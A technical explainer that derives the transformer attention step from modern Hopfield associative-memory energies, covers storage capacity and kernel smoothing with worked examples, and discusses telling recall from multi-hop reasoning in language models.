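# Attention as associative memory, and whether it helps tell recall from reasoning in language models

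## Background: attention, associative memory, recall and reasoning

An associative memory is a system that returns stored content when given a partial, noisy or related cue. The idea comes from psychology. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who sees a picture of a strawberry and remembers its smell and taste. They add that such a memory should correct errors, so that a blurred or distorted picture still brings back the smell and taste. Physicists and computer scientists have been building mathematical versions of associative memory for more than half a century.

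Attention is the operation a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, uses to move information from one place in a text to another. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that one attention step has the same form as one update of a modern kind of associative memory. This result interests researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because they often want to know whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out. If attention is a memory operation, the mathematics of memory might help them tell which.

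### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into scores for the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for translation, with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Later models are far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers.

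Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both take the current vector at a position as input and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes to it stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it.

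Attention is the only part that carries information between positions. Every layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices. The results are a query, which expresses what the position is looking for, a key, which other positions' queries match against, and a value, which is the content the position passes on. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the attention formula:

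$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a match score for every pair of positions, namely the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dot products of long random vectors tend to be large, since their variance equals $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a range where training works. The softmax then turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ that belong to one query into positive weights that add up to one:

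$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these weights. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the same scores by five gives the best match more than 99% of the weight. This factor is called the inverse temperature, β, and the larger it is, the closer the weighted average comes to a plain lookup. Language models also mask later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and the text before it.

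The MLP layer works on each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. It can use information from other tokens only after attention has brought that information to its position.

### The 1982 Hopfield network

The physicist John Hopfield developed the classic mathematical model of associative memory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for it. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), he explained the goal using a literature reference, "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". A good memory should return the whole reference from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would do so even if the user misspelled the name as "Vannier".

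Most of the ingredients of Hopfield's memory model already existed. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) traces artificial threshold neurons to 1943 and notes that Amari, Anderson and Kohonen had developed recurrent or correlation-based memories by the early 1970s. Hopfield added a way to treat retrieval as movement downhill in energy, which made it possible to prove that the process ends.

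The network has $N$ units, each of which is either on or off. The algebra is simplest if on is $+1$ and off is $-1$. A memory is a pattern $\xi^\mu$, one particular setting of all the units, and the network stores $p$ such patterns in the connections between units:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\xi_i^1\xi_j^1+\xi_i^2\xi_j^2+\dots+\xi_i^p\xi_j^p}{N}\quad\text{for } i\neq j,\qquad J_{ii}=0$$

Two units thus get a positive connection if they agree in most of the patterns and a negative one if they mostly disagree. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connections between nerve cells change when the cells are active together. Every pattern contributes to every connection, so no single connection holds a readable copy of any memory.

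To retrieve a memory, one sets the units to the cue and then updates them one at a time. Each update adds up the input from the other units, $h_i=\sum_j J_{ij}s_j$, and sets unit $i$ to the sign of that sum. The energy function assigns a number to every state $s$ of the network:

$$E(s)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}s_is_j$$

The energy function is quadratic because each term multiplies the states of two units. Substituting the storage rule shows that, apart from a constant, the energy equals $-\frac{N}{2}\sum_\mu (m^\mu)^2$, where the overlap $m^\mu$ is 1 if the state matches pattern $\mu$ exactly and near 0 if the two are unrelated. A state that closely resembles a stored pattern therefore has low energy.

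Updates never raise the energy. When unit $i$ flips, only the terms that contain $s_i$ change, and because the connections are symmetric, the energy changes by $2s_ih_i$, where $s_i$ is the value before the flip. A unit flips only if its value and its input have opposite signs, so this change is negative. Since every flip lowers the energy and the network has finitely many states, it eventually stops changing.

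A network with four units is small enough to check by hand. It stores the single pattern $(+1,+1,-1,-1)$ and starts from the cue $(+1,+1,-1,+1)$, in which the last unit is wrong. The input to that unit is $-3/4$, so it flips to $-1$. The other three units already match the signs of their inputs, so they don't change. The energy drops from 0 to $-1.5$, and the pattern is complete. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one of them, and the same procedure restored every unit.

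The guarantee applies only to networks with symmetric connections that update one unit at a time, and the stable state they reach may not be the right memory. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units with five stored patterns from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Storing more patterns increased errors, which became severe once the number of patterns passed roughly $0.15N$, where $N$ is the number of units.

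### Returning the pattern itself or its partner

In the examples so far, the cue is a damaged version of the thing the network returns. This is autoassociation. A heteroassociative memory returns something else that it has paired with the cue, such as a name for a face. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, set out both in the same notation. The memory stores pairs of a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$ by adding their products into a matrix, and a query $q$ then retrieves

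$$\hat v=\sum_n (q\cdot k_n)\,v_n$$

which is an average of the values, weighted by how well the query matches each key. If the keys and the values are the same vectors, the memory is autoassociative. Keeping them apart allows each to do its own job. Gershman and colleagues compare the keys to the index of a book, which is good for finding a subject but contains nothing of what the book has to say about it.

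Hopfield saw a weakness in linear paired memories of this kind. Suppose the memory pairs stimulus $S_1$ with output $O_1$, and $S_2$ with $O_2$. The ambiguous cue $0.6S_1+0.4S_2$ then produces $0.6O_1+0.4O_2$, which is generally meaningless. His own network selects one memory instead of blending the two, because its units respond only to the sign of their input.

Attention combines features of both designs. It is heteroassociative, since a head matches on keys and returns values, but the softmax gives it much of the selectivity that the linear memory lacks. For the same ambiguous cue and orthogonal keys of unit length, the match scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and a softmax with an inverse temperature of 20 puts about 98% of the weight on $O_1$. The difference between keys and values still matters when applying results from memory theory, because, as *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative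 model* (2024) notes, most work on associative memory deals with autoassociation. Its theorems describe a cue that moves toward a stored pattern, so they apply directly to how a head matches a query to keys, but only indirectly to the values it returns.

### What "retrieval" can mean in a language model

Researchers use the word "retrieval" for at least three different events inside a language model, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

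If a model continues the prompt "Mara's locker is number 417. On Tuesday Mara opened locker number" with "417", it has copied the number from the context, because the number is invented and training could not have supplied it. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that do this kind of copying in small transformers without MLP layers. Such a head matches the current token to an earlier one and uses the information there to raise the probability of a particular next token. The keys and values of the current input make up a context memory, which the system discards when inference ends, as *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) notes.

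The prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" does not contain the word "Paris", so the association has to come from the model's parameters, its weight memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, similarly divides memory into long-term memory in the parameters and short-term memory in the model's temporary internal states. It also reports two rival hypotheses about where in the weights facts are stored, one pointing to the MLP layers and the other to attention.

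The answer to "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is Austin, and the natural way to get there is through Texas. Texas is the bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the prompt does not mention. If a model solves the problem in steps, its earlier layers have to compute some representation of Texas and write it into the residual stream, and its later layers have to look up that intermediate result and use it.

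Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether that happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They identified internal features that represented Texas, suppressed them, and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it did represent the intermediate step internally, and its answer depended on that step. But Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model also used a memorized shortcut alongside the two-step route. They report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

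Attention can fetch Mara's locker number and a freshly computed Texas with the same operation. In both cases, a head compares a query with keys from the current input and returns a weighted average of values. The locker number comes from a token the user typed, while Texas comes from what earlier layers derived, but the attention formula has no term for where the content came from.

### Recall and compositional computation

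Here, recall means producing an answer from a single association in weight memory. Compositional computation means producing an answer by combining two or more pieces of information through intermediate results. This is a narrower definition of "reasoning" than many people would want, but it can be tested.

Multi-hop reasoning is hard to test because a model can answer correctly by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and the bridge entity linking the two facts is 1984. But a model could also say "United States" because the actress's name and that country often occur together, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.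 Yang and colleagues therefore counted a success only if the model answered both single-fact questions correctly and answered the combined question without writing down the bridge entity. They also dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, along with questions that a model might get right by guessing. By their standards, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts.

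The two-step ability that remained varied with the type of bridge entity. Across 41 models, the best ones combined the facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only around 6% of the time when it was a year, so a model's two-step ability shouldn't be treated as a single quantity.

A behavioral test of this kind shows that a shortcut is unlikely, but showing that the model uses the intermediate step requires an intervention, such as swapping Texas for California. As a working standard, an answer counts as compositional if the known shortcuts are ruled out and changing the intermediate result changes the answer accordingly. It counts as recall if it depends on one stored association and stays the same when the supposed intermediate changes. The evidence for recall is weaker, since a researcher who finds no dependence on Texas may have looked in the wrong place.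 The categories can also overlap, as the Dallas example shows.

Whether a model recalls an answer or reasons its way to it matters to someone inspecting the model, even when the answer is right, because the two lead to different predictions about the next question. If a model has memorized "the capital of the state containing Dallas" as a unit, its correct answer doesn't show how it will do with an obscure town, or with a fact that has changed since training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns who has won a presidential election and can repeat the news, yet fails to name the new president's spouse, although it can say whom that person married.

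They also tested three large open models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", without letting them write intermediate steps. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names so that memory couldn't help, the models answered every two-fact question correctly. When the facts were only in their weights, the models got 37–64% right, even though the test included only facts that the model had already answered correctly one by one. That figure fell to 12% or less for chains of four or more facts.

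In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the failure under controlled conditions. They trained a small transformer from scratch on made-up facts, giving it every individual fact but only some of the two-fact combinations. The model eventually reached perfect accuracy on new combinations when both facts had appeared in other combinations during training, but stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared only by itself. An evaluator who tested only the first kind of combination would have credited the model with a general skill.

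Models seem to learn late to combine even facts given in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a puzzle of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. By contrast, the models in *ImplicitHop* had perfect two-fact scores, but they were far larger and had been trained much more. At either scale, fluent answers to single questions are poor evidence that a model can combine the facts.

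So the distinction between recall and reasoning matters, and behavior alone often fails to reveal it. The memory view of attention might help, because composition requires a later lookup to use the result of an earlier one, and memory theory supplies quantities that one could measure at each lookup, such as how far the best match stands out from the others. But it might not, because we would expect sharp, successful lookups in both recall and reasoning.

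## How one attention step equals one memory update

The 1982 network has binary units and a matrix of connections that mixes all its patterns together, while an attention head compares real-valued vectors and passes the scores through a softmax. Three changes to the energy function, in 2016, 2017 and 2020, led from the first to the second.

### From squares to exponentials

Apart from a constant and a positive factor, Hopfield's energy is minus a sum of squares:

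$$E(s)=-\sum_\mu(\xi^\mu\cdot s)^2$$

The dot product $\xi^\mu\cdot s$ is the number of units on which the state agrees with pattern $\mu$, minus the number on which it disagrees. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a general function $F$:

$$E(s)=-\sum_\mu F(\xi^\mu\cdot s)$$

They mostly studied powers, $F(x)=x^n$. In their account, the original network makes retrieval errors because the square lets several memories contribute similar amounts to the energy. Suppose a network of 100 units is in a state equal to one stored pattern, so that their dot product is 100. A second pattern has a dot product of 20 with that state. With squares, the correct pattern contributes 25 times as much as the second, which is a small margin if there are hundreds of other patterns. With fourth powers, it contributes 625 times as much.

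The network still updates one unit at a time. It compares the energy with that unit on and off, holding all other units fixed, and keeps the setting with the lower energy. For $n=2$ this gives the same result as Hopfield's rule.

Krotov and Hopfield illustrate the gain with a network of three units that stores four patterns, one for each row of the truth table for "exclusive or". The third unit is on if exactly one of the first two is. Suppose the first two are both on, so the third should be off. If it is off, the dot products with the four patterns are 3, −1, −1 and −1. If it is on, they are −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 either way, so the quadratic network cannot distinguish the two states. The cubes add up to 24 in the first case and −24 in the second, so a network with $n=3$ gives the right answer, even though it stores more patterns than it has units.

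In *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) let the power grow without limit, which led them to $F(x)=e^x$. In the 100-unit example, the correct pattern now outweighs the other by a factor of $e^{80}$. They proved that such a network can store exponentially many random patterns and still repair a fixed fraction of wrong units in one pass.

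These changes also affect how the memory stores its contents. With squares, one can add all the patterns into a matrix of pairwise connections and then throw the patterns away. Pairwise connections are not enough for higher powers or exponentials. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Attention Mechanisms in Transformers* (Bal, 2020) points out that the explicit weight matrix then disappears from the energy, which now compares the state with every stored pattern separately. An attention head likewise compares its query with each key.

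### An energy for real-valued vectors

Queries and keys are vectors of real numbers, so a memory with units of $\pm1$ can't describe attention. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* adapted the exponential energy to real-valued patterns and states. Let $x_1,\dots,x_p$ be the stored patterns, each now a vector of $d$ real numbers, and let $X$ be the matrix that has them as columns. The state is also a vector of $d$ real numbers. Call it $q$, since it will turn out to be the query. The energy is

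$$E(q)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{p}e^{\beta x_i\cdot q}+\frac{1}{2}\|q\|^2+\frac{1}{\beta}\log p+\frac{1}{2}M^2$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern. The last two terms are constants that keep the energy from falling below zero, and they have no effect on retrieval.

The first term is minus the log-sum-exp of the match scores. Log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation of the maximum and lies between the best match score and that score plus $(\log p)/\beta$, so a state that matches some pattern well has low energy. This term alone would not give a usable memory, because a real-valued state, unlike a binary one, has no fixed length and could keep lowering its energy by growing in the direction of a pattern. Adding half the squared length of the state to the energy keeps the state from growing without limit.

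With a single stored pattern $x$, the expression reduces to $\frac{1}{2}\|q-x\|^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at $x$. When several patterns are stored, their bowls merge, and $\beta$ controls how much.

### Deriving the update

The gradient is zero at a minimum of the energy, but we can't solve the resulting equation directly because $q$ appears on both sides. The concave-convex procedure, a general optimization method, replaces this hard problem with a series of easy ones. It requires an energy that is the sum of a convex part, which curves upward, and a concave part, which curves downward. Here $\frac{1}{2}\|q\|^2$ is convex and minus log-sum-exp is concave.

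First comes the gradient of log-sum-exp. The factor $\beta$ from differentiating the exponentials cancels the $1/\beta$ in front, which leaves

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\beta x_i\cdot q}\,x_i}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j\cdot q}}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}q)$$

This is an average of the stored patterns, weighted by a softmax. The softmax comes from taking the slope of the energy's first term, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

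Next, let $q_t$ be the current state and $a_t$ the average above, computed at $q_t$. The procedure replaces the concave part with its tangent at $q_t$, a linear function with slope $-a_t$. The energy then becomes

$$B(q)=\frac{1}{2}\|q\|^2-a_t\cdot q+\text{const}=\frac{1}{2}\|q-a_t\|^2+\text{const}$$

which is again a simple bowl. Its lowest point is $a_t$, so the new state is

$$q_{t+1}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}q_t)$$

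If the 1982 network updated all its units at once, its rule would be $\mathrm{sign}(XX^{\top}q)$. Both rules score the state against every pattern and then combine the patterns according to the scores. The new rule applies a softmax to the scores, while the old rule uses the raw scores and takes the sign of the result.

The tangent also shows why an update never raises the energy. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the bowl $B$ lies on or above the true energy everywhere and touches it at $q_t$. Moving from $q_t$ to the bottom of the bowl at $q_{t+1}$ lowers $B$ by $\frac{1}{2}\|q_{t+1}-q_t\|^2$, so the true energy falls by at least that much.

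Gradient descent gives the same formula with a shorter derivation. The gradient of the energy is $q-X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}q)$, so subtracting all of it from $q$ cancels the old state and leaves only the average. Bal derives the update this way, and *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) notes that the two derivations agree when the step size is 1. A step that large can overshoot on many functions, but the tangent argument explains why it is safe on this one.

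### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* proves that repeated updates lower the energy toward that of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and another update changes nothing. The change in the state at each update also shrinks toward zero. If only finitely many stationary points have that energy, the state converges to one of them.

The theorem does not establish how many updates this takes, or whether the resting state resembles the cue, the closest pattern or any single pattern. The resting state may not have the lowest energy in the landscape, or even be a local minimum, since the proof allows for saddle points, where the energy rises in some directions and falls in others.

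The 2020 paper proves that one update lands very close to a resting state if the stored pattern stands out clearly enough from the others. Later papers sometimes overstate what it proved. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* says the rule converges to the global minima of the energy, and Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Hopfield Networks*, write that the update reaches a local minimum in a single step.

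Even then, retrieval is only approximate. The softmax gives every pattern some positive weight, so if all patterns have the same length, their weighted average can come close to one of them but never equal it. Santos, Niculae and colleagues contrast this with the 1982 network, whose sign function can restore a pattern exactly, in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024). They replace the softmax with functions that can set weights to zero, and show that this makes exact retrieval possible with real-valued vectors too.

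### From the update to attention

Three substitutions turn this update into the attention formula. The state becomes the query, which the head computes with its matrix $W_Q$. The stored patterns become the keys in the context memory, which the head computes with $W_K$. The inverse temperature becomes $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$.

With the queries and keys of all positions as the rows of $Q$ and $K$, $X$ becomes $K^{\top}$, and the update for every query at once is

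$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)K$$

So far, only the names and layout have changed. This is still one step of the memory, and it returns an average of keys. Attention returns an average of values, so *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* multiplies the result by another matrix, $W_V$. If $Y$ is the matrix of token vectors, the values are $YW_KW_V$, because $K=YW_K$. A transformer computes its values directly from the tokens, as $YW_V$, and the paper replaces the product $W_KW_V$ with a single matrix.

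Because of that replacement, a transformer's head can match two tokens equally well and still pass on different content from each. If it computed its values from its keys, two tokens with the same key would have to pass on the same content. The head's output is an average of the values, which no longer lies in the space where the energy is defined. The proof that energy falls therefore applies only to the average of the keys, which the head never computes.

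The equivalence claimed in the paper's title is therefore exact for the attention weights. It is exact for the output only in a special case that Santos and colleagues describe, a single head with identity projection matrices, where the queries, keys and values are all the unaltered input vectors.

$\beta$ also corresponds exactly to attention's scaling factor, $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, but it doesn't determine how sharp the memory is by itself, because match scores also grow with the lengths of the vectors. The original transformer used keys of 64 numbers, so $\beta=1/8$, which would make the memory very blurry if queries and keys were unit vectors. If each of the 64 numbers in a query and a key instead has a typical size of 1, both vectors have a length of about 8, and their dot product is about 64 times that of unit vectors with the same directions. Multiplying this larger dot product by $1/8$ has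 the same effect as using unit vectors with $\beta=8$. Training can lengthen or shorten queries and keys, so a model can learn how sharp each head should be even though $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is fixed. Bal also considers the interpretation of $\beta$ as an inverse temperature tenuous in practice, because of the normalization layers around attention.

### One step by hand

Suppose a memory stores three patterns, $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the query is $(0.9,0.1)$. All three patterns have length 1. The match scores are

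$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9,\qquad 0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.6=0.78,\qquad 0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times0=-0.9$$

At $\beta=5$ the scaled scores are 4.5, 3.9 and −4.5, and their exponentials are about 90.0, 49.4 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.646, 0.354 and less than 0.001. The new state is the average of the patterns with these weights. The same calculation for three values of $\beta$ gives:

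| $\beta$ | Weight on $(1,0)$ | Weight on $(0.8,0.6)$ | Weight on $(-1,0)$ | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.401 | 0.173 | (0.574, 0.241) |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.354 | < 0.001 | (0.929, 0.213) |
| 20 | 0.917 | 0.083 | < 0.001 | (0.983, 0.050) |

At $\beta=0.5$ the memory barely distinguishes between the three patterns. Even the one that points away from the query gets 17% of the weight, and the output is not close to any of them. At $\beta=20$ the step works as expected of a memory, moving the state from a distance of 0.14 to 0.05 from $(1,0)$.

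At $\beta=5$ the pattern $(1,0)$ gets the most weight, almost twice as much as the next pattern, but the new state is 0.22 away from it, farther than the query was. The update still lowers the energy, from 0.142 to 0.133. Lower energy doesn't have to mean a smaller distance to the best match. A second update would move the state again, so one step has not reached a minimum.

The memory becomes an attention head if the three patterns are keys with the values 10, 20 and 30. The weights stay the same, and the output is 17.5 at $\beta=0.5$, 13.5 at $\beta=5$ and 10.8 at $\beta=20$.

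### Similarity, separation and projection

The step from keys to values replaced one part of the memory and left the rest alone. Millidge and colleagues generalize this and write every memory that answers in a single step as

$$\text{output}=P\cdot\mathrm{sep}\big(\mathrm{sim}(M,q)\big)$$

Here $M$ contains the stored patterns and $q$ is the query. A similarity function scores the query against each pattern, a separation function exaggerates the differences between the scores, and a projection matrix $P$ turns the result into an output. The memory is autoassociative if $P$ contains the stored patterns themselves and heteroassociative otherwise. Known models then differ only in which parts they use:

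| Model | Similarity | Separation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 Hopfield network | Dot product | None | Stored patterns |
| Sparse distributed memory | Number of differing bits | Cutoff | Paired patterns |
| Dense associative memory | Dot product | Polynomial | Stored patterns |
| Continuous modern Hopfield network | Dot product | Softmax | Stored patterns |
| Attention | Dot product | Softmax | Values |

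Pentti Kanerva proposed sparse distributed memory in 1988. The model compares a long binary query with stored addresses, activates every address within a certain distance of the query and adds up the contents paired with those addresses.

The separation function is the slope of the term that lowers the energy for good matches. In the 1982 network that term is a square, whose slope is linear, so the scores keep their relative sizes and the network separates its memories poorly. The slope of $x^n$ is proportional to $x^{n-1}$, and the slope of log-sum-exp is the softmax.

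Millidge and colleagues swapped the parts one at a time in memories that stored images and completed them from one half. With the dot product as the similarity, performance fell quickly for low-degree polynomials as the number of images grew, but much less for an exponential or a plain maximum. The softmax did worse than a tenth-degree polynomial, but only because they had set $\beta$ to 1. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between pixels, performed about as well as the dot product on handwritten digits and much better on Tiny ImageNet, a set of more complex images.

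They conclude that once separation is strong enough, the similarity function is what limits retrieval. A very sharp softmax returns the pattern with the highest similarity score, even when that pattern is the wrong one. This problem is probably smaller in language models than pixel comparisons suggest, because a transformer in effect learns its own similarity function through its query and key matrices. *Adaptive Hopfield Network* (2025) starts from the same scheme and makes the similarity adaptive.

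All selection happens before the projection, so autoassociative and heteroassociative versions of a memory should have the same capacity when separation is strong. Millidge and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

The attention formula can also be read without reference to memory, as an older statistical method called kernel smoothing. For example, a sensible way to estimate the price of a house from recent sales is to average the known prices, giving more weight to similar houses. The function that turns similarity into weight is called the kernel. Nadaraya and Watson each proposed this kind of estimator in 1964, and *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) traces attention back to it.

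Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, made the connection a year before the Hopfield result. They write attention as

$$\sum_i\frac{k(q,k_i)}{\sum_j k(q,k_j)}\,v_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad k(q,k_i)=e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q$ is a query, $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. Strictly speaking, a kernel has to be symmetric, so that swapping its two inputs makes no difference. Attention breaks that rule, since it uses one matrix for queries and another for keys. Tsai and colleagues allow asymmetric kernels for this reason, but found that symmetric ones performed about as well in translation and text prediction.

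Kernel smoothers usually weight by distance, and attention weights by dot product. Expanding the squared distance shows how the two relate:

$$e^{\beta q\cdot k_i}=e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|q-k_i\|^2}\;e^{\frac{\beta}{2}\|k_i\|^2}\;e^{\frac{\beta}{2}\|q\|^2}$$

The first factor is a Gaussian bump centered on the key. The middle factor puts an extra weight on each key, and it cancels in the softmax if all keys have the same length. The last factor is the same for every key, so it always cancels. *DiScoFormer* (2025) states the general result that one attention head computes a Gaussian kernel smoother with an extra weight for each key, and that the match is exact when the keys have equal length.

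The three patterns in the worked example have equal length, so their weights depend only on how far each one is from the query. Doubling the second pattern to $(1.6,1.2)$ would raise its match score from 0.78 to 1.56, well above the 0.9 of $(1,0)$, even though it would be about nine times as far from the query as $(1,0)$ is. A token may therefore receive a large attention weight just because its key is long.

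The two readings share a formula but differ in what the output should be. A memory should ideally return one stored item, so a blend looks like interference, whereas a smoother is meant to blend. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) connects them through a problem in which the query $q$ is a noisy copy of an unknown original. Suppose the original is equally likely to be any of the stored patterns, all of the same length, and the noise added to each coordinate is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that pattern $x_i$ is the original is proportional to $e^{x_i\cdot q/\sigma^2}$. These probabilities are the softmax weights for $\beta=1/\sigma^2$, and the weighted average of the patterns is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

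This gives another interpretation of the awkward result at $\beta=5$. If the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45, the query $(0.9,0.1)$ could easily have come from $(0.8,0.6)$, and $(0.929,0.213)$ is the best available estimate of the original. Smart and colleagues asked why the Hopfield correspondence involves only one update when memory theory is about running many. In the denoising problems they studied, a trained attention layer made a single update, and stopping there gave better answers than retrieving a stored vector exactly.

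## How many patterns the memory can hold

An attention step works as a lookup only if the best match outweighs all the others put together, and this gets harder as the memory fills up. Storage capacity is the number of patterns a memory can hold and still retrieve. For a network of 100 units, published formulas give anything from five patterns to more than a quadrillion. The formulas describe different memories and define successful retrieval differently. They differ in whether a few units may be wrong, whether every pattern must be retrievable or only a typical one, and whether the cue is perfect or damaged.

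### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose the 1982 network stores $p$ random patterns in $N$ units and starts exactly on one of them. A unit keeps its value if its input has the right sign. The starting pattern contributes a signal of about 1 in the right direction. The other patterns contribute roughly $pN$ terms of size $1/N$ with random signs. Most of these cancel, and the remainder, called crosstalk, has a typical size of $\sqrt{p/N}$. The unit flips if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. With 100 units and 14 patterns, the typical crosstalk is 0.37 and about 0.4% of units flip. With 50 patterns, it is 0.71 and about 8% flip.

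Each wrong unit also disturbs the input to the others, so errors can spread. Calculations from statistical physics put the limit at about $0.138N$ patterns if a small share of wrong units is acceptable. Beyond this limit, neighboring memories merge into states unrelated to any of them.

Krotov and Hopfield extended the analysis to energies built from $n$-th powers. Flipping one unit lowers the right pattern's dot product with the state from $N$ to $N-2$, which changes its term in the energy by about $2nN^{n-1}$. An unrelated pattern's dot product is around $\sqrt N$, so its term changes by around $2nN^{(n-1)/2}$. With random signs, the changes from $p$ such patterns add up to about $\sqrt p$ times that amount. The change in the right pattern's term is therefore larger as long as $p$ is small compared with $N^{n-1}$. *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues,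 2025) traces this polynomial growth in capacity to work from 1987.

Demircigil and colleagues proved that an exponential energy raises the capacity to about $2^{N/2}$. The table gives values from the formulas for 100 units, but these are only a rough guide because the formulas hold for large networks.

| Energy | Success criterion, starting from a perfect cue | Number of random patterns | For $N=100$ |
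|---|---|---|---|
| Square | A few wrong units allowed | $0.138N$ | 14 |
| Square | A given pattern has no errors | $N/(2\ln N)$ | 11 |
| Square | No pattern has errors | $N/(4\ln N)$ | 5 |
| Fourth power | A few wrong units allowed | Order $N^3$ | About 9,000 |
| Fourth power | A given pattern has no errors | $N^3/(30\ln N)$ | About 7,000 |
| Exponential | No pattern has errors | $2^{N/2}$ | About $10^{15}$ |

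These results are for autoassociative memories, but *Associative memories* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short argument that covers keys paired with arbitrary values. Let each key be a random list of $d$ entries of $\pm1$. The dot product of a key with itself is $d$, and the chance that two different keys have a dot product above $d/2$ shrinks exponentially with $d$. If no pair exceeds $d/2$, the right key contributes $e^{d}$ to the softmax and each of the others at most $e^{d/2}$, so the right key gets more than half the weight unless there are around $e^{d/2}$ keys or more. If the values are also made of $\pm1$ and the memory takes the sign of its output, more than half the weight is enough to recover the right value, because the other values combined can't change the sign of any entry. The number of dimensions therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of keys.

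### What the bound for real-valued patterns guarantees

The theorem that people usually cite for attention comes from *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. It concerns random real-valued patterns of equal length, and it counts a pattern as stored if the pattern has a sphere around it, not overlapping any other pattern's sphere, in which every starting point leads to the same resting state. With probability $1-\delta$, the number of patterns the memory can store is at least

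$$p\ge\sqrt{\delta}\;c^{\frac{d-1}{4}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ depends mainly on $\beta$ and the length of the patterns. (The paper writes $N$ for the number of patterns and $p$ for the failure probability.)

The paper gives two settings in which the theorem applies, both with $\beta=1$ and a failure probability of 0.001. For $d=20$ and $c=3.1546$, the bound is $0.0316\times3.1546^{4.75}$, or about 7 patterns. For $d=75$ and $c=1.3718$, it is about 11. Both bounds are smaller than $d$.

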